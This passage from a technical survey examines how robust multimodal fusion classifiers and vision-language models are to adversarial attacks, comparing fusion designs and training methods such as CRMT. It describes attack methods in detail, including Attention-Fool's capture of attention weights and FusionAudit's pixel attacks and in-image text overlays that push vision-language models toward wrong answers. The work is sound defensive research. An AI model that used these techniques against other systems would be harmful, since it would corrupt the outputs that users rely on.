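*Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) mixes an ordinary image classifier with an adversarially trained one. Averaging the two networks' probabilities gave better combinations of clean and robust accuracy than averaging their logits. A version that adjusts the mixture to each image reached 85.21% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and 38.72% under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. The average can therefore include a fragile network without that network determining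 every prediction. However, most attacks are designed for logits, and applying them directly to probabilities can give uninformative gradients and make the model look more robust than it is, so Bai and colleagues take the logarithm of the averaged probabilities before running the attack.

Averaging probabilities, the safer rule, can lower accuracy on clean data. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) compared the rules on CREMA-D, a set of videos in which actors express emotions, using ensembles of two to eight single-modality models. At every ensemble size, averaging logits was the most accurate and averaging raw probabilities the least. Calibrating each modality's confidence before averaging the probabilities gave results in between. This makes sense because an unusually high score on clean data often reflects unusually good evidence, and averaging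 probabilities discards much of that information.

Calibration also changes how well averaging protects against an attack on one stream. It divides a model's logits by a constant called the temperature, chosen to make its probabilities more accurate. If this lowers the confidence of the clean streams, the attacked stream can override them more easily. A temperature of 0.5 instead doubles the two clean margins from 1 to 2, so each clean stream gives "wash" a probability of 88.1%, and "wash" wins with an average of 58.7%. As the temperature approaches zero, averaging probabilities becomes a majority vote, so two clean streams always win if they agree, but the attacker decides between them if they disagree.

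The median has the same strength and weakness. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) proposes it for ensembles of equivalent image classifiers because a single outlier can sway an average of logits or probabilities. In the three-stream example, the median of 1, 1 and −20 is 1, so "wash" wins. But if the two clean margins are 3 and −1, the median of all three is −1 and "cut" wins. With only two streams, the median is the same as the average.

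### Audio against vision on Kinetics-Sounds

Zequn Yang and colleagues tested two-stream models that concatenate features from an image encoder and an audio encoder. One of their datasets was Kinetics-Sounds. They attacked one stream at a time with PGD, limiting the total size of the change to 1.0. They also tried leaving each stream out at test time. "Joint" in the table means ordinary training on both streams with a single loss, and CRMT is the training method that they propose:

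| Training | Clean | Vision attacked | Audio attacked | Vision missing | Audio missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 64.3% | 61.6% | 11.0% | 48.0% | 23.0% |
| Adversarial | 65.6% | 63.2% | 36.9% | 48.2% | 26.2% |
| CRMT | 75.8% | 68.2% | 32.7% | 56.0% | 59.1% |
| CRMT and adversarial | 76.2% | 69.8% | 46.4% | 54.7% | 62.6% |

The attack on vision lowered the jointly trained model's performance by 2.7 percentage points, and the attack on audio lowered it by 53.3. Removing the audio also did much more harm than removing the images, which is consistent with the model relying mostly on sound. The two attack budgets have no common scale, so the two attack results alone don't prove that audio is the weaker modality. But audio was also more vulnerable in tests that varied the attack size, both under joint training and under three training methods meant to improve robustness.

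Attacking the images did less harm than leaving them out. The model evidently used the images, but a perturbation of this size didn't change the evidence from them much. Attacking the audio did more harm than leaving it out, because the perturbation produced confident evidence for wrong labels.

The gap between the two attacks could come from differences in the encoders' sensitivity, in the model's reliance on each modality, or both. Zhang and Zhang estimated the encoders' sensitivities in an ordinary concatenation model on Kinetics-Sounds at 8.74 for audio and 6.31 for vision. Audio was thus about 1.4 times as sensitive, a small difference compared with the gap between the attacks. That would be consistent with a large difference in reliance, but the estimates come from a separate experiment, so they can't confirm it.

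Zequn Yang and colleagues trace the imbalance to joint training, which uses a single loss computed from the fused scores. Once the audio is enough to classify most training clips correctly, the loss is small and the image encoder learns little more. The image encoder's margins stay narrow, and the last layer gives more weight to audio. Both effects lower the bound if audio is also the more sensitive modality.

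### Training for larger margins and better weights

Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training (CRMT) is meant to correct both effects. In an ordinary linear layer, the same weights determine each modality's evidence and how much it counts, so changing one also changes the other. CRMT separates them. Within each modality, it makes the labels' weight vectors unit length and perpendicular to one another. A separate number for each modality and label, $a_k^{(m)}$, sets how much that evidence counts.

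Training has two steps. The first adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\log \sum_{m=1}^{2} \frac{\sum_{k\neq y}\exp(s_k^{(m)})}{\exp(s_y^{(m)})},$$

where $s_k^{(m)}$ is modality $m$'s own score for label $k$. With two labels and margins of 5 for audio and 0 for vision, the two terms of the sum are about 0.007 and 1. Almost the whole penalty comes from vision, so it mainly pushes the image encoder to improve. The second step freezes the encoders and their weight vectors and adjusts only the numbers $a_k^{(m)}$, so as to raise the average lower bound over the training set. An average over many clips is a compromise, since one set of weights cannot suit them all.

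On Kinetics-Sounds, CRMT without adversarial training raised accuracy under the audio attack from 11.0% to 32.7% and clean accuracy by 11.5 points. The model became much less dependent on sound. Without audio, it classified 59.1% of clips correctly, compared with 23.0% for joint training. The attack still did much harm, since the same model was far more accurate with no audio than with attacked audio.

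The results against attacks on both modalities are less consistent. The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under PGD with a total perturbation size of 0.5. UCF101 contains videos of 101 human actions, and its two modalities are single frames and optical flow (the motion between frames). VGGSound has 309 classes of sound events, and its modalities are images and audio.

| Training | Kinetics-Sounds | UCF101 | VGGSound |
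|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 64.3% / 26.8% | 74.2% / 43.1% | 49.6% / 5.6% |
| CRMT | 75.8% / 46.8% | 78.9% / 43.3% | 52.6% / 12.4% |
| Adversarial | 65.6% / 50.7% | 72.8% / 59.8% | 50.9% / 40.9% |
| CRMT and adversarial | 76.2% / 60.2% | 75.9% / 60.2% | 53.8% / 41.4% |

CRMT alone raised robust accuracy by 20 points on Kinetics-Sounds, but by only 0.2 on UCF101. Adversarial training raised it more than CRMT did on all three datasets. Adding CRMT to adversarial training gained another 9.5 points on Kinetics-Sounds, but about half a point on each of the other two. CRMT therefore clearly helped on the dataset where one modality was known to dominate, but the evidence for it as a general defence is much weaker. Unlike adversarial training, it improved clean accuracy on every dataset.

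Balancing the modalities isn't enough by itself either. Zequn Yang and colleagues also tested three existing methods meant to stop one modality from dominating training. All three improved accuracy under PGD on Kinetics-Sounds and VGGSound but lowered it on UCF101, in the worst case from 43.1% to 20.5%. In tests of CRMT's parts on UCF101, the perpendicular weight vectors alone did not improve robustness, but each of the two training steps did, and using both worked best.

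Food-101, a dataset of dishes with images and text, provides an even more lopsided case. A jointly trained model had 82.2% clean accuracy, 78.3% without the images and only 5.0% without the text. PGD on the images lowered accuracy to 72.8%, and CRMT raised that to only 73.1%. The attacks targeted only the images, because gradient steps do not work directly on words. They therefore did not test the text, which nearly determined the label by itself.

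CRMT's theory also applies only when the streams stay separate, so the experiments on a transformer whose streams exchange information used only the first training step.

### Teaching a weak modality what to rule out

In *Multimodal Negative Learning*, Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025) extended the bound to late fusion of complete single-modality classifiers. Their fused score is a weighted average of logits, with weights $w_m$ that sum to 1. Each modality's margin $\xi_m$ is its own logit for the correct label minus its own logit for the label that is the closest rival in the fused score. The bound is the joint bound derived above, with $w_m$ in place of $c_m$, $\xi_m$ in place of $\zeta_m$, and no constant $\beta$.

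They worry that making a weak modality imitate a strong one destroys information that only the weak one has. In their experiments, video classifiers that copied the audio classifier's full predictions began to get clips wrong that video had got right and audio had not. Their alternative copies only the predictions for wrong labels. For each training example, a modality becomes the guide if it gives the correct label both a higher probability and a larger margin than the other modality does. If neither modality wins on both counts, there is no guidance for that example. The added loss is

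$$-\sum_{k\neq y} P_k^{\text{guide}} \log P_k^{\text{weak}},$$

and training treats the guide's probabilities as fixed, so the weak modality cannot drag the strong one down. The ordinary losses for the fused prediction and for each modality still apply, and the guidance starts only after a warm-up period.

On its own, the guidance loss would be lowest if the weak modality put all its probability on wrong labels, and only the ordinary loss prevents that, so Gong and colleagues' description of the guidance as suppressing wrong labels is not quite accurate. Suppose the guide gives 80% to "wash", 15% to "cut" and 5% to "pour". With both losses weighted equally and the fused loss left aside, their sum is lowest when the weak modality gives these labels about 83%, 12.5% and 4.2%. The guidance therefore works like a softened label, training the weak modality to treat some mistakes as more plausible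 than others and discouraging complete confidence.

In the main experiments, this improved plain late fusion on all four datasets. The noisy results below are for the strongest Gaussian noise tested:

| Dataset | Clean, late fusion | Clean, with guidance | Noisy, late fusion | Noisy, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVSA (sentiment; images and text) | 76.9% | 79.5% | 55.2% | 63.0% |
| Food-101 (dishes; images and text) | 90.7% | 92.8% | 58.0% | 62.1% |
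| NYU Depth V2 (indoor scenes; images and depth) | 70.0% | 71.1% | 60.6% | 63.8% |
| CREMA-D (emotions; audio and video) | 68.0% | 73.7% | 52.4% | 57.3% |

The results on noisy CREMA-D data are uncertain because five runs of plain late fusion had a standard deviation of 7.4 points, more than the gain of 4.9. The benefit was smaller for two methods that adjust the modalities' weights to each input, ranging from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 2.7 depending on the dataset and the amount of Gaussian noise. Gong and colleagues explain that such methods give a weak modality little weight, so enlarging its margin has little effect. The theory also fits these methods poorly because the proof uses the same weights before and after the perturbation.

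A more serious limitation is that the evaluation contains no adversarial attacks. It uses random noise for images and audio and blanks out text. The experiments show that guidance helps with poor recordings and missing text, but they provide very little evidence about whether it helps against an attacker.

### Larger margins do not always mean more robustness

Gong and colleagues conclude from their bound that larger margins in the single modalities make the fused model more robust. This is true if the sensitivities stay the same, but they may grow too. For example, multiplying every logit by ten makes every margin ten times larger, but it also makes every sensitivity ten times larger, because the same change in the input now moves the logits ten times as far. The bound is unchanged, and the model gives each input, attacked or not, the same label as before.

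Increasing the margin of just one modality can even lower the bound. In the worked example with equal weights, the margins were 2 and 1, the sensitivities 4 and 1, and the radius 0.73. Doubling the logits of modality 1 gives margins of 4 and 1, sensitivities of 8 and 1, and a radius of $5/\sqrt{65} \approx 0.62$. Multiplying the logits of modality 2 by eight instead has the same effect as changing the weights to 1/8 and 1, and raises the radius to 1.12, the best possible value. Both changes increase a margin, but the effect on the radius depends on which modality gains influence and how large its margin is relative to its sensitivity.

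The first step of CRMT is open to the same objection, since an encoder can lower the penalty by producing larger features. The second step does account for sensitivity, and the method was at least tested against real attacks. However, larger margins can complicate those tests because the gradient of the loss shrinks as a model becomes more confident, and an attack that depends on this gradient may fail for numerical reasons. An attack that lowers the margin directly would be a useful check.

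Zhang and Zhang report both margins and sensitivities. Their training method skips examples in which any modality's features have an abnormal size, on the assumption that the input is corrupted. Compared with ordinary concatenation, the method lowered the estimated sensitivity on Kinetics-Sounds from 8.74 to 4.83 for audio and from 6.31 to 4.26 for vision. It also raised the average margin from 1.82 to 2.67 and the average safe radius from 0.073 to 0.185. This is better evidence than margins alone, but the sensitivities are estimated from the encoders' local slopes on the validation set, and an encoder may be steeper elsewhere. The accuracy tests again used noise and missing inputs, so it is unknown how the model would perform under an attack on its audio.

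## Attention-based and early fusion: how a perturbation spreads

In late fusion, an attack on the soundtrack cannot change the image features. It can when the streams exchange information inside the network, because the model then computes its image features partly from the sound. The late-fusion bound also no longer applies, since it assumes the clean stream's margin stays the same during the attack.

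### How cross-attention combines two streams

In cross-attention, the queries come from one stream and the keys and values from another. For an image patch with query $q$ and $n$ audio tokens with keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$, the matching scores $s_j$, the softmax weights $a_j$ and the weighted sum of values $o$ are

$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s_i}}, \qquad o = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j v_j.$$

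Here $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing as $d$ increases. A transformer adds the output $o$ to the patch's previous representation, so the patch keeps some of its own content. Each layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel.

The attention weights sum to one. When all the keys come from the audio, the weights can only favour some audio tokens over others, so the patch has to take in something from the audio even if the sound is useless. The audio can receive almost no weight if the keys come from both streams.

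### What a perturbed token changes

Suppose an attacker alters audio token $j$. This changes the token's value, and it also changes the token's key and therefore its score. If the changes are small and the query comes from a clean image, the output changes by about

$$\Delta o \approx a_j\,\Delta v_j + a_j\,\Delta s_j\,(v_j - o).$$

The $\Delta v_j$ term changes the information that the token passes on, in proportion to the weight the token already has. The $\Delta s_j$ term changes that weight, giving the token a larger share and pulling the output towards its value.

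An attacker can make false content far more effective by raising its attention weight. If three keys each have a score of 1, each gets a third of the weight. Raising the attacked token's score to 4 gives it $e^4/(e^4 + 2e)$, or about 91%, and leaves the other two with less than 5% each. Suppose each value is a single number, positive for "wash" and negative for "cut", and the two clean tokens have a value of 1. With equal weights, the attacked token needs a value below −2 to make the output negative. With 91% of the weight, it only needs a value below about −0.1. An attacker can't do this if the model averages its streams with fixed weights, because the attacked stream's share stays at a third.

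The false content also becomes part of the image patch's representation. The next layer computes the patch's query, key and value from this altered representation, so other tokens now receive false evidence from an image the attacker never changed. For example, suppose that in each layer every token keeps 80% of its representation and takes 20% from the other stream. After one layer, 20% of the clean stream's content comes from the attacked stream. After two layers it is 32%, and after three it is 39%. Discarding the attacked stream at that point would still leave much of the false content in the clean stream.

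By the same calculation, 39% of the attacked stream's content then comes from the clean stream, so the exchange can also help correct the false evidence. Real networks are not linear mixtures, however, and a stream's share of the content may not match its effect on the label. We therefore need experiments to determine whether the exchange helps the attacker or the model.

### Attacks that capture the attention weights

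Ordinary gradient attacks make little use of the attention weights. In the formula above, the effect of a changed score is multiplied by $a_j$, so the gradient is tiny for a token with little weight, even if a large change in its score would give it nearly all the weight. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) found that in transformers for image classification and object detection, the gradient through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. PGD therefore mostly changes the content, as if the weights were fixed.

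Their own attack, Attention-Fool, raises the loss and adds a second goal, which is to raise the score of one chosen key for as many queries as possible. It works on the scores before the softmax, where the gradient is not yet small. The attacker could completely repaint a small square of the image, covering 0.5% of the picture for ViT-B, a standard image transformer. ViT-B's accuracy was 85.0% on clean images, 13.5% under ordinary PGD and 2.6% under PGD with the second goal. Part of this gap came from weak optimisation. PGD with momentum, which carries over part of each step into the next, reduced accuracy to 3.1% without the second goal and 0.1% with it.

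The effect was larger for DETR, a model that finds objects in an image. One version's average precision fell from 54.4 to 31.8 under the ordinary attack and to 2.1 under the combined attack. An attack that only drew attention to a single key in the first attention layer, without using the model's output, was just as damaging. But for a smaller version of DETR and a smaller square, this attention-only attack did no better than the ordinary one.

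One key can capture so many queries because training places the queries close together in one region and the keys in another. A key that moves towards the queries therefore becomes the best match for nearly all of them. Large projection weights make this easier by turning small input changes into large changes in the key. In ViT-B's first layer, a measure of the largest such amplification rose from 0.80 before training to 61 after it.

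Lovisotto and colleagues attacked only images, by repainting an easily visible square, so their numbers do not carry over to faint perturbations of one stream among several. They note that the same attack objective would work on cross-attention, where the captured queries would belong to a clean stream. Tests of attention-based fusion that use only ordinary PGD may therefore overstate its robustness.

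### When attention turns away from a bad stream

Attention could instead protect a model if training teaches it to give an unreliable stream little weight. Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues tested this idea in *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture* (2026). The term "global workspace" comes from a theory in cognitive science that specialised brain systems exchange information through a shared space of limited capacity. In their model, frozen encoders map every modality into one shared feature space. A small attention module then computes a query from the equally weighted average of the modalities and a key from each modality, and gives each modality a single weight.

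They trained only this module on corrupted data. In Simple Shapes, which describes each geometric shape with an image, a text and a list of attributes, they added random noise to the encoded inputs of two of the three modalities. In MM-IMDb, which contains film posters and plot summaries, they damaged one of the two with up to four realistic corruptions at once. The module learned to give a modality less weight the more corrupted it was, but the correlation between weight and corruption was weaker on MM-IMDb (−0.29) than on Simple Shapes (−0.64).

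The module for the shapes had 4,544 trained parameters. Two competing fusion methods, trained end to end on the noisy data, had 92,578 and 113,340, and they did worse than the module at most noise levels not used in training. In another test, one modality was always noisy during training and was the only clean one during testing. Accuracy fell by less than five percentage points, so the module had learned something general about noisy features rather than a fixed preference for certain modalities.

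These tests used noise rather than attacks. Heavy noise makes features look unusual, and a module can learn to recognise that. But an adaptive attacker can keep the features looking normal or raise the attacked modality's score. The attacker can also influence the query, because it is computed from an average that includes the attacked modality. All the methods performed poorly when the test noise differed from the training noise, so they are less likely to withstand an adaptive attack.

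The best fusion design under noise may differ from the best one under attack. *Attentive Fusion Enhanced Audio-Visual Encoding for Transformer Based Robust Speech Recognition* (2020) compared early, middle and late fusion of sound and video for recognising speech in noisy recordings. Early fusion did best in every noise condition and late fusion did worst. When the sound is merely unclear, combining it early with video of the speaker's lips can help the model interpret it.

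### Early against late fusion under attack

Karren Yang and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they tested attacks. In preliminary experiments, they classified human actions in UCF-101 videos using two to five frames from each, and attacked one frame. Their early-fusion model joined the frames side by side into one picture, which a single network processed. Their late-fusion model processed each frame separately and averaged the outputs.

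| Number of frames | Early, clean | Early, one frame attacked | Late, clean | Late, one frame attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.7% | 16.3% | 72.4% | 46.9% |
| 3 | 70.2% | 20.8% | 73.0% | 62.0% |
| 4 | 68.3% | 20.0% | 74.0% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 70.9% | 22.5% | 73.5% | 67.0% |

With five frames, the attack lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points for the late-fusion model and 48.4 for the early-fusion model. Adding clean frames to go from two to five raised accuracy under attack by 20 points for late fusion and six for early fusion. Yang and colleagues suggest that late fusion mostly keeps the attack from affecting feature extraction for the clean inputs, whereas early fusion lets the attacked input influence it repeatedly.

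That explanation fits, but frames of one video are an easy case because they show almost the same thing, so four clean frames can usually replace the fifth. On the kitchen clips, where the modalities contribute more distinct information, averaging the streams' scores had given near-zero accuracy under attack.

The second comparison used the film reviews from CMU-MOSI, with one modality attacked at a time. A transformer that mixed the three modalities from the start classified 15.9% of reviews correctly when the audio was attacked, 18.2% for video and 27.5% for text. The late-fusion model's results were 56.9%, 51.2% and about 39%. Guessing would give 50%, so the attacks often turned the transformer's correct answers into wrong ones. But the two models had different architectures, and Yang and colleagues don't report the transformer's accuracy on unattacked reviews. If it was much lower than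 the late-fusion model's, the attacks don't explain the whole gap.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) made a more gradual comparison in *Audio-Visual Event Recognition through the lens of Adversary* by adding the video features to the audio network at four different points. They used AudioSet, a collection of two million YouTube clips labelled with 527 types of sound. The attack changed only the audio, using the same perturbation for every clip. The scores are mean average precision, which is 1 for a perfect model.

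| Where the video features join | Clean | Audio attacked | Share of clean score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the input, next to the spectrogram (early) | 0.41 | 0.07 | 17% |
| Before the audio network's attention layers | 0.41 | 0.19 | 46% |
| After the attention layers | 0.44 | 0.21 | 48% |
| At the final predictions (late) | 0.44 | 0.27 | 61% |

Models that fused audio and video later kept more of their score under attack. An audio-only model's score fell from 0.392 to 0.104 under an attack of the same size. The early-fusion model did worse than that even though its video was clean, so adding video amplified the weakness of the audio. The late-fusion model's score under attack was more than twice the audio-only model's.

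However, the models that Li and colleagues compared differed in more than where they fused audio and video. The late-fusion model had complete audio and video branches and by far the most parameters, while the early-fusion model had the fewest and processed the video features with a network built for sound. The early-fusion model may therefore have learned less from the video, which would have left it with less unperturbed evidence to use.

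### A case where early fusion did better

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, tested object detectors for self-driving cars and found the reverse. They built early-fusion and late-fusion versions of YOLOv4, a standard detector, to combine a camera image with a depth map from a laser sensor. The early version stacks colour and depth into one five-channel image, while the late version extracts features from each sensor separately and joins the results near the end. They trained every model from scratch because a network pretrained on ordinary photographs might learn to rely on the camera and ignore the laser.

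On clean scenes from the Waymo driving dataset, average precision was 0.361 for early fusion and 0.350 for late fusion, compared with 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for depth alone. When the attacker could change every pixel of the camera image, early fusion was substantially more robust than late fusion. When the attacker could change only the pixels on cars, or move the laser points, the two designs were almost equally robust. After adversarial training, the difference was small under every attack. Results on a second driving dataset were very similar.

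Both fused versions were also more robust than a single-sensor detector under the same attack. This differs from the kitchen and AudioSet results, perhaps partly because the inputs differ. Colour and depth line up pixel by pixel, so the first layer of the early version can compare them at every point. A spectrogram and video features don't line up this way, so joining them at the input gives the network little to compare. This is only a plausible explanation, as Wang and colleagues did not test why early fusion did better.

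In *Trustworthy and Robust Machine Learning for Multimedia*, Nakano, Zuzak and colleagues built early, intermediate and late fusion versions of a small image network for handwritten and spoken digits. The early version stacks the picture of a digit with a sound spectrum of the same size, the intermediate version joins the streams after two of the network's three blocks, and the late version joins them just before the last layer. Late fusion was the most robust to FGSM and PGD attacks on the picture, while intermediate fusion was the most robust to PGD attacks on the sound. The best place to fuse therefore depended on which modality was attacked, even with the same data, network family and attack method.

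All three versions were more robust to an attack on one modality than a model that used only that modality. The audio-only model's accuracy fell to about 60% at the smallest budget, 0.01, while the fused models stayed above 60% up to a budget of about 0.04, even under attacks on both modalities. But sound was easier to attack than images, and attacking both inputs damaged the fused models more than attacking the image damaged the image-only model. Nakano and colleagues conclude that adding an easily perturbed modality can make a classifier less robust overall.

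### Studies of a single fusion design

Experiments that attack only one design cannot show how the point of fusion affects robustness, but they do show how much other factors matter. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-Scale Audio Visual Learning*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2022) concatenated encoded audio and video and attacked each stream with the same numerical budget. On Kinetics-Sounds, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 6.6% when they attacked the video, but only to 85.6% when they attacked the audio. An audio-only model performed poorly in their experiments, so the fused model probably relied on the video. Zequn Yang and colleagues found the opposite on the same dataset. Their jointly trained model combined its streams in much the same way, also by concatenation, but was far more vulnerable to an attack on its audio.

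On AudioSet, the same design was more balanced. Its clean score of 0.427 fell to 0.310 with attacked audio, 0.339 with attacked video and 0.182 with both attacked. An attacked audio-only model scored 0.183, so adding video gave no extra protection when the attacker could change it as well.

This can also happen when the streams are more alike than sound and video. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*, attacked MFNet, a network that labels every pixel of a street scene from a colour image and a thermal image. They measured how much of the clean score remained under PGD. The score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over nine classes. The attack budgets are in brightness levels out of 255.

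| Budget | Colour attacked | Thermal attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.8% | 55.2% | 35.0% |
| 20 | 36.9% | 40.6% | 27.6% |
| 40 | 28.6% | 33.2% | 27.3% |

At the largest budget, attacking the colour image alone did nearly as much damage as attacking both images, possibly because the overlap score could not fall much further. With both attacked, it was 0.103, roughly what a model would get if it labelled only the background correctly and missed the other eight classes. Yu and colleagues say the fused model was as vulnerable as a single-sensor one, but they report no single-sensor results, so the recovered share is unknown.

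### FusionAudit: eighteen vision-language models

The largest comparison is by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FusionAudit*. They tested 18 openly available vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, and sorted them into three levels:

- Four projection-based models, such as LLaVA-1.5, attach a separately trained image encoder to a language model through a small connecting module.
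- Seven shallow-fusion models, such as Qwen2.5-VL, learn from images and text together on a large scale, but the image tokens enter the language model only once, at the start.
- Seven deep-fusion models either insert image features again at several layers, as Qwen3-VL does, or process both modalities in shared layers from the beginning, as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 do.

In all of these, the language model's attention layers mix image and text tokens at every level, so none is late fusion in the sense used so far. "Deep" here means that the streams exchange more information, whereas Li and colleagues used "deeper" for fusion that happens later.

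The test set had 1,500 questions about charts, scanned documents and mostly natural images. Every attack changed only the image. Three attacks used PGD with 40 steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The first pushed the image encoder's features away from their clean values, the second raised the loss over the whole correct answer, and the third, MANTIS, focused on the first token where the correct answer and a chosen wrong answer differ. Two more attacks wrote a wrong answer into the image, one as an obvious overlay and the other, using an image editor, as text that looked like part of the scene. The success rates count only questions that a model had answered correctly before the attack.

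| | Projection-based | Shallow fusion | Deep fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 34.5% | 68.4% | 77.7% |
| Attack on encoder features succeeds | 45.2% | 40.7% | 16.5% |
| Attack on whole answer succeeds | 69.0% | 54.2% | 39.8% |
| MANTIS succeeds | 88.8% | 73.7% | 56.8% |
| Text overlay succeeds | 26.5% | 20.9% | 13.2% |
| Natural-looking text succeeds | 15.3% | 34.5% | 28.2% |
| At least one attack succeeds | 97.0% | 88.4% | 75.6% |

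All three pixel attacks succeeded most often against the projection-based models and least often against the deep-fusion models. The order was the same for MANTIS with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. In deep-fusion models, 24.6% of the correct answers withstood the two simpler pixel attacks but failed under MANTIS, compared with 15.2% in projection-based models. A comparison based only on the simpler attacks would therefore have exaggerated the advantage of deep fusion.

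An overlay can receive a large attention weight without deciding the model's answer. In one example, a banner on the image stated that the correct answer was "yes". Qwen3.5-2B's attention on the banner, relative to its area, rose from 2.49 to 4.85, but the model still gave the correct answer, "no". Across the shallow and deep groups, the overlay more than doubled this attention ratio. The deep-fusion models could read the overlay in 81.0% of cases when asked to, but they gave its wrong answer to the actual question in only 11.6%.

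### Why fewer failures can be harder to undo

Zhang and colleagues also tried to locate where the attacks take effect. For each model, they took up to 40 questions on which the whole-answer attack had succeeded and reran the model on the attacked image. They replaced the activations from the first layer up to a chosen layer with those from the clean image, then computed the remaining layers from there. They counted a failure as undone if the correct answer returned for any choice of layer. This happened in 92.2% of failures for projection-based models, 62.6% for shallow fusion and 25.6% for deep fusion. They could not test two older models this way for technical reasons.

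It may seem odd that the models with the fewest failures also had the failures that were hardest to undo. But the two measurements have different denominators. The success rate is a share of all correct answers, while the recovery rate is a share of the answers that the attack had already changed. Multiplying the group averages gives a rough picture of what happens to 100 correct answers:

| Per 100 correct answers | Projection-based | Shallow fusion | Deep fusion |
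|---|---|---|---|
| Changed by the attack | 69 | 54 | 40 |
| Changed, and undone by clean activations | 64 | 34 | 10 |
| Changed, and not undone | 5 | 20 | 30 |

Deep-fusion models thus had far fewer failures that restoration could undo and more that it could not. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to image features that re-enter the computation at layers after the restored ones. If they are right, false evidence is spreading through the network, as in the three-layer calculation.

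This is probably not the whole explanation. In shallow-fusion models, image tokens enter only once, so repeated entry cannot account for the drop from 92.2% to 62.6%. And if the restoration covered every token up to the last layer, the first word of the answer would have to match the clean one in any of these models. The results must therefore depend partly on details of the procedure, such as which tokens it restored or how the model produced the later words of an answer. Selection may also matter. If a model resists most attacks, the few that succeed probably had an unusually strong effect and would be harder to undo whatever the architecture.

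The samples were also small, with 24 to 40 failures per model, and they were the first failures in the dataset's order instead of a random selection. The recovery rates are evidence that the failures differ between the groups, but they do not measure how much a deeper exchange of information adds to the damage.

### Depth or other differences?

The three groups of models in *FusionAudit* differ in much more than fusion. The projection-based models are mostly older and answered only about a third of the questions correctly, and a model that only just gets an answer right may be easy to push into an error. Six of the seven deep-fusion models belong to the Qwen family. Zhang and colleagues call the trends across fusion levels correlational, because model family, size and training data change along with the level.

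Comparing related models of similar size removes some of these differences:

| Model | Fusion | Clean accuracy | Attack on whole answer succeeds | MANTIS succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | shallow | 80.1% | 45.4% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | deep, repeated entry | 82.5% | 41.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | deep, shared layers | 82.7% | 38.3% | 39.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | shallow | 65.3% | 45.3% | 71.5% |
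| Gemma4-E4B | deep, shared layers | 62.7% | 46.7% | 72.4% |

Moving from shallow fusion in Qwen2.5-VL-7B to deep fusion in Qwen3-VL-8B lowered the success rate of MANTIS by only 2.4 percentage points. Between the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3-VL-4B, the rate rose slightly, from 59.5% to 61.1%. In the Gemma family, the deep-fusion model was no more robust than the shallow one. MANTIS succeeded 39.2% of the time against Qwen3.5-9B and 72.4% against Gemma4-E4B, although both models use shared layers from the beginning. That 33-point gap is about twice the difference between the average success rates against shallow-fusion and deep-fusion models.

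The averages also depend heavily on a few models. Without Qwen-VL-Chat and DeepSeek-VL-7B, the two oldest models in the shallow group, the group's average for MANTIS falls from 73.7% to 65.3%, and about half of the difference from the deep group disappears. Differences between model families and generations therefore explain the results better than fusion depth does. Shared layers may explain some of the Qwen3.5 models' robustness, but these models also had newer training data and methods, and there is no sign in the Gemma comparison that shared layers help by themselves.

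The smaller experiments have a similar problem, because moving the fusion point also changed the number of parameters in the AudioSet models, the architecture in the film-review models and the amount of separate processing in the car detectors. Late fusion did better in most of these direct comparisons. There is good reason to expect this when the clean streams can classify the input by themselves, because an attack cannot reach their features. But the car detectors are a counterexample, and no single design did best in the digit experiments.

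The audio-visual transformer of Nagrani and colleagues allows a cleaner test because one setting determines the layer where the streams begin to exchange information. Researchers could train a version for each starting layer, keep the data, size and training the same, and attack one stream at a time, both with ordinary PGD and with an attack on the attention weights. Until someone does this, the evidence supports treating early exchange as an additional route for an attack, but not ranking models by fusion depth.

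## Shared information: what the clean modalities can repair

Clean streams can correct the label only if they contain the evidence that the attacker falsified. Suppose the kitchen classifier has to choose among "wash a cup", "wash a plate", "cut bread" and "cut a carrot". The sound distinguishes washing from cutting, and the images show both the action and the object. The verb is shared information, which either stream can supply, while the object is private to the images. If an attacker alters the images, the sound of washing can still rule out cutting, but it can't show whether the person is washing a cup or a plate.

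### Equally accurate, unequally robust

Kim and Ghosh express this idea in a linear model. Source 1 consists of a private part $z_1$ and a copy of a shared part $z_3$. Source 2 consists of a private part $z_2$ and another copy of $z_3$. The true label is the sign of $\beta_1 \cdot z_1 + \beta_2 \cdot z_2 + \beta_3 \cdot z_3$, and the fused model adds up one score from each source:

$$s_1 = \beta_1 \cdot z_1 + g_1 \cdot z_3, \qquad s_2 = \beta_2 \cdot z_2 + g_2 \cdot z_3.$$

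On clean data the two copies of $z_3$ are identical, so the predictions depend on $g_1$ and $g_2$ only through their sum. Every split with $g_1 + g_2 = \beta_3$ gives exactly the right predictions, even one that takes the shared part from a single source.

These equally accurate models differ under attack. If the attacker can change each entry of source 1 by up to $\epsilon$, the margin can fall by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights on source 1. Write $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ for the sums of absolute values in $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$. An attacker who can choose either source will choose the one with the larger total, so the best split solves

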